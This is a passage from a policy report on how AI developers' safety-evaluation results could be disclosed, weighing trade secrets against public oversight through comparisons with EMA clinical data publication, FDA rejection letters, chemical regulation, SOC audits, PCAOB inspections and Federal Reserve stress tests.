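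Tier 1 is for the public. It includes the research question, scientific field, general method, models tested, background of any human participants, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations of the study. Developers should report results on public benchmarks in full, and give one example question from a private benchmark with any hazardous details removed.

Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, important vendors and other AI developers. Members may see fully specified threat models (detailed accounts of how someone might cause harm with the model), in-depth methods, detailed interpretations of the results and descriptions of how the developer enhanced the model for testing.

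Tier 3 is for the developer and others directly responsible for protecting against the risk, sometimes including a government agency. It covers specific vulnerabilities, the data used to make a model better at a biological test, and private test datasets. Information about a vulnerability can go to more people after the developer fixes it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

An item's tier can depend on the test result. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but might not if the test showed that the model was unusually easy to exploit. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, which is the kind of claim made about Tern 4. They have a good point, because outsiders need to check whether the test was hard enough to find the ability, and the developer has found little that would be dangerous to publish.

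The tiers deal mainly with misuse, so a developer can use them to check for danger but still needs to check for commercial value separately. The Forum mentions proprietary material only in passing, and a company worried about trade secrets would be unlikely to share its in-depth methods with "other AI model developers". Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but too few agreed to put them in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles such as the use of tools. The commercial test would allow about the same.

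### Legal limits on forced disclosure

A developer may also argue that the government has no right to make it publish something. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and the First Amendment limits its power to compel speech. Three cases, one each on pesticides, cigarettes and AI training data, give some idea of how these arguments might apply to safety evaluations.

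In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a chemical company, objected to a federal law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish health and safety data that companies had submitted to get pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so forcing their disclosure can be a taking, depending on what the government had promised. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could seek compensation if the agency disclosed such data from those years. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted its data, so it had no claim if the agency followed them.

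The Court also concluded that a drop in sales after published data reveal a product's harmful side effects is not the taking of a trade secret, because the loss comes from customers valuing the product less and not from rivals gaining an advantage. An AI developer that lost customers over an alarming test score would be in much the same position. It would have a stronger claim if a law forced it to publish its elicitation code.

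In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that required them to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, which the state could publish. A federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down as an uncompensated taking. The lists would have revealed much of what the companies had spent heavily to keep secret, and the lead opinion was not convinced that publishing them would do much for public health. The state also offered the companies little in return for disclosure. The same could be true for AI developers in California, who do not need a licence to release a model and so may not have accepted disclosure as a condition of getting one.

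A law that required developers to publish their full training recipes, with no exception for trade secrets, would be open to the same takings claim as the Massachusetts law. A takings claim against SB 53 looks much weaker, because SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and lets developers redact trade secrets.

In the third case, which is still open, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data. The law requires a high-level summary covering twelve topics, including the data's sources, the size of the datasets (which developers may give in ranges), and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on generalizations about the industry and had not shown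 what made its own data distinctive, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. A developer defending a redaction could fail in the same way if it says only that the material is "commercially sensitive".

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the judge's First Amendment reasoning. He treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The judge saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on this point.

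xAI appealed. At a hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of its case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

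Supporters of AB 2013 sometimes play down what it requires. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the required summary to an ingredient label. The comparison doesn't help their argument, because Massachusetts lost its case over a list of ingredients. However, a general summary reveals far less than a ranked list of ingredients for every brand.

If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013, a duty to publish test scores will also look more likely to survive a legal challenge, because scores are facts that customers can use to compare models. A company might have more success challenging a duty to publish its opinion on whether a risk is acceptable, since courts tend to be more suspicious of laws that compel opinions.

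### OpenAI's perplexity release

In November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published a measure of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5 and including an unreleased internal model. The measure appears in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that developers typically treat such data as closely guarded trade secrets.

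To compute the measure, log-perplexity, evaluators give the model text it did not see in training and record the probability it assigns to each token that came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the log-perplexity is −(1/N)(log p₁ + … + log p_N), so better predictions give a lower number. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to choosing among about 2.1.

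These numbers are fairly good candidates for trade secrets. Outsiders cannot measure them because they lack both the code sample and the base models, the versions that exist before later training turns them into products. Rivals can also use the numbers. Pachocki concedes that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better.

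With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft soon ran its own base model on the same code and reported a score of 0.819, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft could now see roughly how far it was behind OpenAI's best, but it did not learn how to lower its score further, because OpenAI did not explain how it had lowered its own.

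The trend gave the public important information about how fast pretraining was improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. In the blog post *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, AI researcher Raschka (2026) called the release "great and rare transparency".

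But without the recipe, it's hard to tell why the trend changed. It could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which would be alarming. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI instead fixed its training problems, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and then scaled up with computing power it already had. Pachocki also gives most of the credit to long-term research and computing investments, and less to automation. To check this, outsiders would need some of the details OpenAI withheld. The measure also misses gains from later training, and developers that process text differently can't compare their scores directly.

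Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Zvi quotes, argues that the release shows such figures "can't be that commercially sensitive" and that Anthropic should publish its own. This is only partly convincing, because a company that is improving quickly may gain more from showing its trend than one that is falling behind, and OpenAI admitted that publication had a downside. Still, a developer that claims such a figure as a trade secret now has to explain why publishing it would do more harm than publication did to OpenAI. Anthropic may also have had an unrelated reason to wait, since it had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until December 14, during which securities law makes new disclosures risky.

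## How medicines and chemicals regulators judge confidentiality claims

California's SB 53 lets AI developers decide what to redact. In the European Union, a drug company must persuade a regulator before redacting anything on commercial grounds, and the regulator refused about three-quarters of claims in the system's first year. The American government also rules on secrecy claims by chemical companies, under a law that does not protect most safety studies from disclosure.

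### How the European Medicines Agency reviews a redaction

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the EU. Since October 2016, under Policy 0070, it has published the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. The reports include an overview, summaries and a full report of each study. In the first year, they averaged about 24,000 pages per application.

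The process starts while the EMA is still evaluating the medicine. On day 121 of a standard application, the agency invites the company to take part, according to Quigley (2023), in *Transparency*. The invitation lists the documents the agency expects to publish, and the company has 14 days to object. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025), a set of questions and answers for industry, tells the company to identify the sections or pages it wants to leave out and say why. The two sides therefore settle what the package contains before they argue about individual passages.

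The company then marks the passages it wants to remove and sends the marked reports to the EMA, at the latest 30 days after the agency's scientific committee gives its opinion on the medicine. Each report comes with a table that lists every proposed commercial redaction and a justification for it. Henry-Eude (2015), in *Guidance to pharmaceutical industry on redacting commercially confidential information*, lists what a justification must do:

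- identify the information
- explain what is innovative about it compared with public knowledge in the field
- name the development programme it relates to
- explain how publication would harm the company's economic interest or competitive position

The EMA has five standard reasons for refusing a claim. The information may already be public, or it may be common knowledge among scientists. The agency may consider that the public interest requires disclosure, a reason that covers a trial's protocol, its main endpoints (the outcomes it measures), its statistical methods and the reasoning behind its sample size. The last two reasons are that the justification for the claim is insufficient or that it is irrelevant.

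Henry-Eude gives examples of justifications that fail. One company wrote that it had spent a lot of time and money developing its analytical methods. Another wrote that nobody had published the results in a journal. A third argued that readers might take the information out of context and misjudge the product's safety. AI developers could easily make all three arguments. The third is the most worrying because a company could use it to hide almost any bad result.

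The EMA asks for more detail if it needs to, then returns the table with a decision on each claim. The review takes up to 84 days, and the deadline for publication is 120 days after the committee's opinion. The company applies the decisions and declares that the reports are the same ones it submitted for scientific review, so that it can't write a more polished version for the public.

A company can challenge the EMA's decision in the EU's General Court. While the court considers whether to suspend the decision, the EMA publishes a version without the disputed passages, so a dispute over one table doesn't delay thousands of pages. If a company fails to submit a complete package, the agency publishes a notice of non-compliance, according to Covington's *EMA Publishes Proactive Disclosure Guidance* (2016). The penalty is mild, but every company complied in the first year.

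The biggest weakness is that the EMA does not publish companies' justifications or its decisions on them. Readers can see that something is missing but not what the company argued, so they can't check whether the agency is too generous.

### How many claims succeed

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers 54 applications and 1,308,244 pages. Companies made 454 claims of commercial confidentiality, and the agency accepted 24% of them. The accepted claims affected 134 pages, or 0.01% of the total.

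The most common problem was insufficient justification, which the EMA recorded 216 times. Companies had apparently got used to marking information as confidential without having to explain why. In 172 cases, the information was already public, and the EMA suspected that companies were not routinely checking this before they filed. Some claims failed for more than one reason.

Of the 109 accepted claims, 34 concerned the exact quantities of inactive ingredients in a product, 24 detailed laboratory methods, 18 future development plans and 11 contracts with suppliers. A rival could use most of this information, and few readers would need it to judge whether a medicine is safe.

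The 0.01% figure makes the claims look rarer than they were, since 19 of the 54 applications had at least one accepted redaction. The policy also covers only clinical reports, and companies describe most of their manufacturing process in a separate part of the application. EFPIA (2024), the European drug industry's trade body, says companies regard anything about manufacturing, including analytical methods and formulation, as confidential. If Policy 0070 covered the manufacturing files, the share of redacted pages would surely be much higher.

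Companies can also avoid the review by leaving confidential information out of the reports. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that a senior official at the drug company Janssen recommended this as the safest approach. It works for a stray remark about a future product, but less well for a trial's results, because clinical study reports follow an international template and the EMA needs the data to evaluate the medicine. AI developers have no such template, so they can leave information out more easily.

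Companies redacted far more of these reports to protect patients' privacy than to protect commercial secrets. They must remove anything that could identify a patient, and the EMA does not formally approve how they do this. In 15 of the 29 first-year applications that were for neither generic medicines nor rare diseases, the company blacked out every patient narrative. These narratives describe what happened to individual patients, such as those who died or became seriously ill during the trial. In eight of the 29, the company removed side effects throughout the study reports. The EMA now tells companies not to redact whole narratives by default and to justify any exceptions. A regulator that checks one ground for redaction but not another should expect companies to redact more on the second, and AI developers could cite "security" or "public safety" instead of "trade secret".

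### Interruptions and present scope

Reviewing claims takes staff, and the EMA had too few to meet its original target of publishing within 60 days of a medicine's approval. It scaled back publication when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and later suspended it for everything except Covid-19 medicines.

The results for those medicines were similar to the first year's. Companies proposed commercial redactions in seven of 46 applications, and the agency accepted some in three. Only 21 pages had commercial redactions, again 0.01% of the total, according to EMA's *Step I scope and updates* (2023). The companies may have learned which claims fail, or had less to hide in applications that governments and journalists were watching closely.

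EMA resumed publishing clinical data for medicines with new active substances that received an opinion from September 2023 onwards (*Clinical data publication*). Since May 2025, the policy has covered all new marketing applications, new uses of existing medicines and "line extensions" such as new strengths. It excludes generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and hybrids, which rely partly on another product's data. It includes applications that the company withdraws, and the plan in *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit* (Quigley, 2024) also included those that the committee rejects. Otherwise, a company could hide a trial with bad results by withdrawing the application. SB 53 has no equivalent for models that a developer decides not to release.

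The EMA published 2,439,274 pages in 2025, according to its *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026), nearly twice as many as in the first year. It also shares some reviews with Health Canada. One agency examines the package and both publish it, so companies don't have to argue the same confidentiality claims twice.

Some redactions are now temporary. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) includes new rules for interim results from blinded studies, where participants do not know which treatment they are getting. Publishing those results early could spoil the study, so a company may withhold them temporarily. An AI developer could likewise publish its private test questions after it stops using the test.

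### American trial registration

American law instead addresses the risk that a company never publishes a trial. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Sponsors must normally post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, though they can delay this for products that are not yet approved.

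Sponsors register trials before they know the outcomes, so anyone can later check for missing results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *Lancet*, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. Companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals, which suggests that disorganisation explains a lot of the missing results, and somewhat more than concealment does.

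Under the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone when the paper came out. The lack of fines probably explains why so many sponsors ignored a clear deadline. Still, outsiders could calculate the percentage, which nobody can do for AI safety evaluations because developers don't register them in advance.

### Rejection letters

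When the FDA decides it can't approve a medicine in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. Before 2025, the public mostly learned about a rejection from the company's press release.

In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs with the companies' press releases (*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*, *BMJ*). They identified 687 statements about deficiencies in 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013, and checked whether each one appeared in a press release. Only 93 (14%) did. For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release, and for another 13, the release matched none of the statements in the letter.

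The omissions included some of the most serious problems. Thirty-two letters asked for a new trial to test safety or efficacy, and 19 of the companies mentioned this. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this. The FDA now cites this research as evidence for publishing the letters. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters* reports the headline figure, that companies omitted 85% of safety and efficacy concerns.

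A company can leave a higher death rate out of a press release without writing anything false, though press releases aren't expected to list every deficiency. Lurie and his colleagues could measure the omissions only because they worked at the agency that held the letters. The EU's AI Office could make the same comparison for AI developers' public summaries, but California would first have to get the full reports from the developers.

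In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters (CRLs), all for products it had since approved. HCPLive (2025) reported that the agency first removed trade secrets and confidential commercial information. DLA Piper's *CRLs made public* (2025) still warned of a risk to companies because the letters often contain trade secrets. In September, the FDA released 89 more and promised to publish future letters promptly. One reason it gave was that sponsors should provide "complete and contextualized information" to investors.

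The FDA kept its promise for about seven months, then stopped publishing drug rejection letters in April 2026. It did so after the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug company, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026). The firm argued that the agency should involve companies more in the process and fully redact all confidential information. The FDA posted 14 more letters on July 10, days after confirming the pause to a reporter.

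The FDA has also proposed a rule that would end its longstanding presumption that the existence of an application is confidential. Its then commissioner asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters' contents. The EMA had mostly settled such questions before it published its first report. It consulted companies, wrote down its grounds for refusal and gave companies a way to object. This was slower, but it made the policy harder to challenge. An AI regulator that starts publishing companies' documents without such a procedure could expect a petition like Covington's.

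### Chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) does not protect the confidentiality of health and safety studies of chemicals that are on the market or for which the law requires testing or advance notice to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Before releasing a study, though, the EPA must remove anything that would disclose how a company makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture.

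Regulators disclose what a chemical does to people but let the company keep secret how the chemical is made. Applied to AI, this rule would make test scores public and keep training methods confidential, with elicitation somewhere in between.

For decades, oversight was weakest for information outside the studies. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company had marked confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged, so many of the others were probably weak too, though the EPA presumably challenged the ones that looked weakest.

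Congress rewrote the US rules on confidentiality claims for chemicals in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. Companies must now certify that they have protected the information, that its release would probably cause them substantial competitive harm, and that they have good reason to believe rivals could not easily discover it by reverse engineering. They must also substantiate most claims when they file them. The exceptions include manufacturing processes, sales figures, customer names and exact production volumes, which are so clearly commercial that no explanation is needed.

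Of the claims that need substantiation, the EPA must review all those that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market and at least a quarter of the rest. It has 90 days to do so. If it refuses a claim, it gives the company 30 days' notice before releasing the information, and the company can sue to stop the release. Reviewing a sample is a sensible compromise for an agency without many staff, because a company can't predict which claims the EPA will check.

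Protection for substantiated claims now expires after ten years unless the company justifies it again. The first claims made under the new rules reached that limit in June 2026. Ten years would be far too long for most AI secrets, since a developer's planning tool from 2016 would have little commercial value now. Even SB 53's five-year period for keeping the unredacted text is longer than most of its contents stay commercially valuable, so a developer could publish much of the text when the period ends instead of deleting it.

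A study showing that a chemical damages the liver is of little use to a reader who doesn't know which chemical it was. Under the reforms, if the EPA accepts that a chemical's identity is secret, it must assign the chemical a unique identifier and use it consistently, so that readers can at least connect all the documents about the same substance. AI developers could do this for unreleased models, but the identifiers might reveal more than intended, as code names and dates in METR's report on Anthropic helped a forum user guess which models were related.

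However, the law generally doesn't require companies to test a new chemical before notifying the EPA, so they can test too little.

### Chemicals in the European Union

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and to produce and submit safety data. Companies must do more tests at higher volumes. ECHA publishes the results of toxicity studies free on its website, along with the safe exposure levels that companies derive from them.

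ECHA also publishes summaries of the studies. A company can ask to keep a summary confidential, but it has to pay a fee and convince ECHA that publication could harm its commercial interests. The fee discourages companies from claiming confidentiality for everything as a precaution. The full study reports usually stay with the companies that own them. REACH normally treats some other details as commercially sensitive, including the complete composition of a mixture and the exact tonnage a company produces.

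A rival can read a published summary but can't copy it into its own registration without the right to refer to the full study, which usually means paying the owner a share of the cost. For tests on vertebrate animals, the rival must ask for existing data before running a new test. If the owner refuses to reach an agreement, ECHA can let the rival use the data, and the owner can then claim a share of the cost. After 12 years, other registrants can use the submitted summaries without paying.

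REACH therefore lets the public read a study's findings, but a company that uses the study to sell its own chemicals must repay part of the cost to the company that paid for the test. Sharing studies also means fewer animals die in duplicate experiments. Companies pay because they need the data to stay on the market. An AI developer does not need another company's test results to release a model, so it has no reason to pay for them.

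### What AI rules could borrow

The EMA's justification table would be easy to adapt. In the invented report on Tern 4, the developer wanted to hide the design of a planning tool. Under the EMA's rules, it might write that the tool combines three copies of the model in a way nobody has published, that the developer plans to use the method in a coding product, and that a rival could copy the method in a few days. That claim should succeed. The lawyer who blacked out the 75% threshold would have to explain how a rival could use that number, and would presumably drop the claim.

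AI rules could also list items that are never confidential, as the EMA does for trial protocols and endpoints. Good candidates are the final score, the threshold, the number of attempts and the type of model tested. Developers could then stop arguing about whether these items are confidential, and would know before running a test that they could not hide the result. The list would need an exception for details that are dangerous to publish, which rarely come up in drug trials.

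Timing is a bigger obstacle. A review that ends four months after the key decision is tolerable for a medicine that doctors will prescribe for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. One solution is for the developer to publish a partial version of the results at release, then restore any passages whose confidentiality claims the regulator later refuses. The EMA treats claims disputed in court this way. Companies might then make weak claims to keep passages hidden during the launch, so the regulator would need to fine them for claims with no reasonable basis.

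The EMA and ECHA can also offer market access in return for disclosure, the kind of bargain the Supreme Court accepted in Monsanto. California has less to bargain with because it does not license AI models.

The hardest thing to transfer to AI is the protection a drug keeps after its maker publishes the data. A patent lasts 20 years from filing. Makers of generic drugs in the EU also can't rely on the original company's trial data for eight years. American law gives similar protection for five years to most new chemical drugs and for 12 to biological ones. Rivals do read the EMA's reports, but reading a trial report doesn't let a company sell another company's drug. According to the agency's survey, most of the website's early users came from the drug industry, and some said they used it to keep up with competitors.

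An AI training method usually has no such protection. A developer could try to patent it, but patent applications are normally published, and the developer would struggle to prove that a competitor was using the method inside its own data centre. Once the method is disclosed, a rival can use it the same week. AI developers therefore have a better case than drug companies for keeping methods secret, and a regulator that copied the EMA's rules without allowing for this would be too strict with them.

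That allowance should not extend to test results. The EMA publishes drug trial results even when they are bad, although a company's patent does not protect it from the harm of publishing them.

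## Giving supervisors the full report and the public a summary

The European Medicines Agency publishes almost every page of the clinical reports it reads. In many other industries, a trusted reader sees the full record and everyone else gets a shorter version. Security auditors, the US regulator of accounting firms and the Federal Reserve all work this way, but they differ in what they withhold and in whether outsiders can tell that the shorter version is fair.

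### Security audits

A company that stores other firms' data has to persuade its customers that the data is safe. It can't let every customer inspect its computers, so it hires an accounting firm to examine its controls, such as a rule that departing staff lose their passwords the day they leave. The accounting firm writes up the results in a standard format called SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls).

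According to the Journal of Accountancy, a SOC 2 report includes a description of the system, a statement by management that the description is fair and the controls are well designed, and the accountant's opinion. If the accountant also examined whether the controls worked in practice, the report describes the tests and their results. Linford & Co, an audit firm, says these details are why SOC 2 reports are restricted to the company's management, its customers and its customers' auditors. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the report.

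A SOC 3 report is the public version of a SOC 2 report, and companies often post it on their websites. Schellman, another audit firm, says it keeps the opinion and management's statement but shortens the description and omits the tests and results. It also doesn't list the controls, according to Withum's *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance*.

Suppose the accountant checks 25 former employees and finds that two still had working passwords a month after they left. The accountant might decide that other controls made up for this and still give a clean opinion. A customer with the SOC 2 report would see the two failures and could ask whether either person had been able to reach its data. Someone with only the SOC 3 report would see the clean opinion, but not the failures, how many people the accountant checked, or whether the company did better than last year.

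The AI equivalent would be a signed opinion that a model does not cross a biological threshold, one that omits the score, the threshold and the number of attempts. It would resemble the nervous lawyer's version of the Tern 4 paragraph with an auditor's signature added. The signature would provide some assurance, but SOC 3 is tolerable mainly because the customers, who bear much of the risk, can get the full report by signing a form. The people at risk from an engineered pathogen are not the developer's customers and could not get the full report this way.

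### The twelve-month rule for accounting firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It visits the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and the law requires it to publish a report each time.

The first part of the report covers individual audits, and the public can read it straight away. The most serious findings, called Part I.A deficiencies, are cases where the accounting firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence to support its opinion. The report names the firm but not the company.

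The second part criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises staff and how it checks that they have no financial ties to the companies they audit. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the PCAOB must keep these criticisms private at first. According to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), the firm has 12 months from the date of the report to show that it has dealt with each criticism. PCAOB staff evaluate its evidence and make a recommendation, then the board decides whether the firm has done enough. If the board decides it hasn't, the firm has 30 days to ask for a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

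A firm can satisfy the board without having completely solved the problem, as long as it has chosen suitable steps and is "making reasonable progress" with them. Continued secrecy therefore doesn't prove that the firm's controls now work. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* describes publication as a judgement on the firm's effort and progress with those particular criticisms during the 12 months, so a published criticism doesn't mean the whole firm is bad.

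In 2024, the PCAOB decided whether firms had fixed the quality-control criticisms in 101 inspection reports. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) says the board was fully satisfied in about 66% of cases. In the other 34%, the firm had failed to fix at least one criticism, which the PCAOB would then publish unless the SEC intervened. The share of all inspection reports with unfixed criticisms is lower, because some reports contain no quality-control criticisms.

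Audit firms are far more likely to satisfy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) on a new criticism than on a repeated one, according to *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a PCAOB staff paper on 34 firms. The board has not endorsed the paper. Firms that failed had often repeated a training course that hadn't worked before, or claimed to have fixed the problem without offering evidence. In one example, only two of the seven partners responsible for reviewing audits attended the training on reviewing them.

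Problems can last for years under this system, as one did at Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms. Deloitte's own checks for the year to December 2020 found that 20% of partners and principals, and 33% of managing directors and managers, had not reported financial relationships. The PCAOB criticised the firm's policies on this after its 2021 inspection, as it had after the previous three, and published the criticism in February 2025, Thomson Reuters reported. The three earlier rounds, under the same rule, had not made Deloitte fix the problem. The firm said it had invested in technology to identify conflicts in real time.

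The PCAOB also released its criticisms of nine smaller firms and foreign affiliates, from reports dated between February and November 2022. The public therefore waited more than two years for all of these criticisms and almost three for some. A delay that long would make the rule nearly useless for fast-changing AI models.

A faster version could still work well. An inspector who found that a developer's elicitation was consistently too weak could give it 60 days to improve before publishing the criticism. Developers would have a reason to cooperate, and the inspector would not have to describe a security gap while it was still open. The delay should apply only to criticisms of how the company works. If the inspector found that a particular model was dangerous, or that the model's test couldn't support the published conclusion, people already using the model shouldn't have to wait to find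 out. The PCAOB makes a similar distinction and publishes findings on individual audits immediately.

The PCAOB now plans to look less at individual audits and more at firms' systems of quality control. The SEC approved changes to the quality-control standard on November 2, 2026, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. In discussion slides, the PCAOB promises "more transparent" public reporting that links results to their causes. But the law makes criticisms of quality control private at first, so unless Congress changes the statute, more of what inspectors find could end up in the private part of the report.

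### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve tests every year whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. It writes a scenario with figures for unemployment, house prices and other conditions, then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and revenue. It publishes each bank's results, so anyone can see which banks would lose the most.

The results also determine how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. Under the Fed's 2020 formula, the bank's extra buffer is the fall in its main capital ratio during the scenario plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If the ratio falls from 12% to 9% and the dividends equal 0.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3% + 0.5% = 3.5%. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, each percentage point of buffer is $10 billion of capital, so banks care a great deal about how the models work.

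Regulators also rate banks from 1 (the best) to 5 on matters such as management and access to cash. They keep these ratings confidential, and a bank may not publish its own. The main reason is that a bad rating could start a run, in which depositors all withdraw their money and destroy a bank that might have recovered. But the secrecy also keeps depositors from learning about a bank's problems. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Fed disclosed in its own review that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors could have used that information earlier, though publishing it might have brought the collapse forward.

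This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to most AI evaluations. A developer that gets a bad safety result may lose customers, but losing them doesn't make its model more dangerous.

The Fed long withheld details of its stress-test models too. American Banker reports that it worried publishing them would make the tests a worse guide to how banks would cope with an unexpected shock. In October 2025, the Fed proposed opening the models, the rules for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios to public comment (Federal Reserve, 2025). Each year it would then publish full documentation of the models by May 15 and release the next year's scenarios for comment by October 15, according to KPMG. The board approved the proposal six to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting.

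Supporters argued that publishing the Fed's stress test models would make the test fairer and more accurate. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) presented the proposals as fulfilling a commitment the board had made the previous December. Another board member argued that banks would have more confidence in the results and that public feedback would improve the models (Federal Reserve, 2025). Four banking and business groups had sued the Fed in December 2024, claiming that its secrecy broke administrative law and denied banks due process. In a joint statement that appears in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they called the Fed's models "of great consequence for the U.S. economy".

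The main argument against publication is that banks could "game the result". A bank that knew the Fed's model underestimated losses on one kind of loan could make more of those loans and hold less capital, without becoming any safer. Other banks could do the same, so a single mistake in the model might expose them all to the same loss. Public comment might catch the mistake first, but a bank that profits from it has no reason to point it out.

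The banks' due process argument is strong because the Fed uses its models to set a binding and expensive requirement for them. The argument is much weaker for AI evaluations under SB 53, where developers choose their own thresholds and usually write the tests. It would become stronger if a regulator used a secret test to decide whether a company could release a model. The regulator could then publish the scoring method and threshold but keep the questions private, so that developers could contest an unfair standard but could not train their models on the answers.

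A more theoretical argument also supports keeping part of a test uncertain. *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) analyses a company that may have evidence of its own quality and a regulator that can run only a rough test. If the company knows it will pass, it may stay quiet about mediocre results and let the regulator assume they are better than they are. The regulator can discourage this by drawing the pass mark at random from an announced range. A company whose quality falls inside that range risks failing and looking as bad as the worst companies, so it prefers to disclose what it knows.

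The paper mentions the Fed's confidential models as a real example of uncertain standards. But the best test in its model is only partly secret, since the company knows in advance how the regulator will draw the pass mark. The model also assumes a fixed probability that the company has evidence, whereas an AI developer can decide not to look for any. The paper therefore offers only limited support for secrecy in AI testing.

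### Who checks that the summary is faithful

In a security audit, the accountant who did the tests also signs the opinion in the public report. Any customer who has the full report can compare the two, although a confidentiality agreement may prevent the customer from telling anyone about a discrepancy. The company being audited pays the accountant, who therefore has a reason not to upset it.

The PCAOB is more independent of the firms it inspects, but outsiders can't see how it settles the final text of its reports. A firm has 30 days to object to a draft, and the board can then change the findings. The firm can also appeal to the SEC. The law keeps all of this confidential.

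This secrecy became a problem in August 2026, when the PCAOB published surprisingly good results for the Big Four accounting firms. Inspectors had found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at these firms in 2023 and 20% in 2024, but only 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, argues in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that chance can't explain the drop. The firms had been improving for years, but that trend would have produced a 2025 rate of 14% to 17%.

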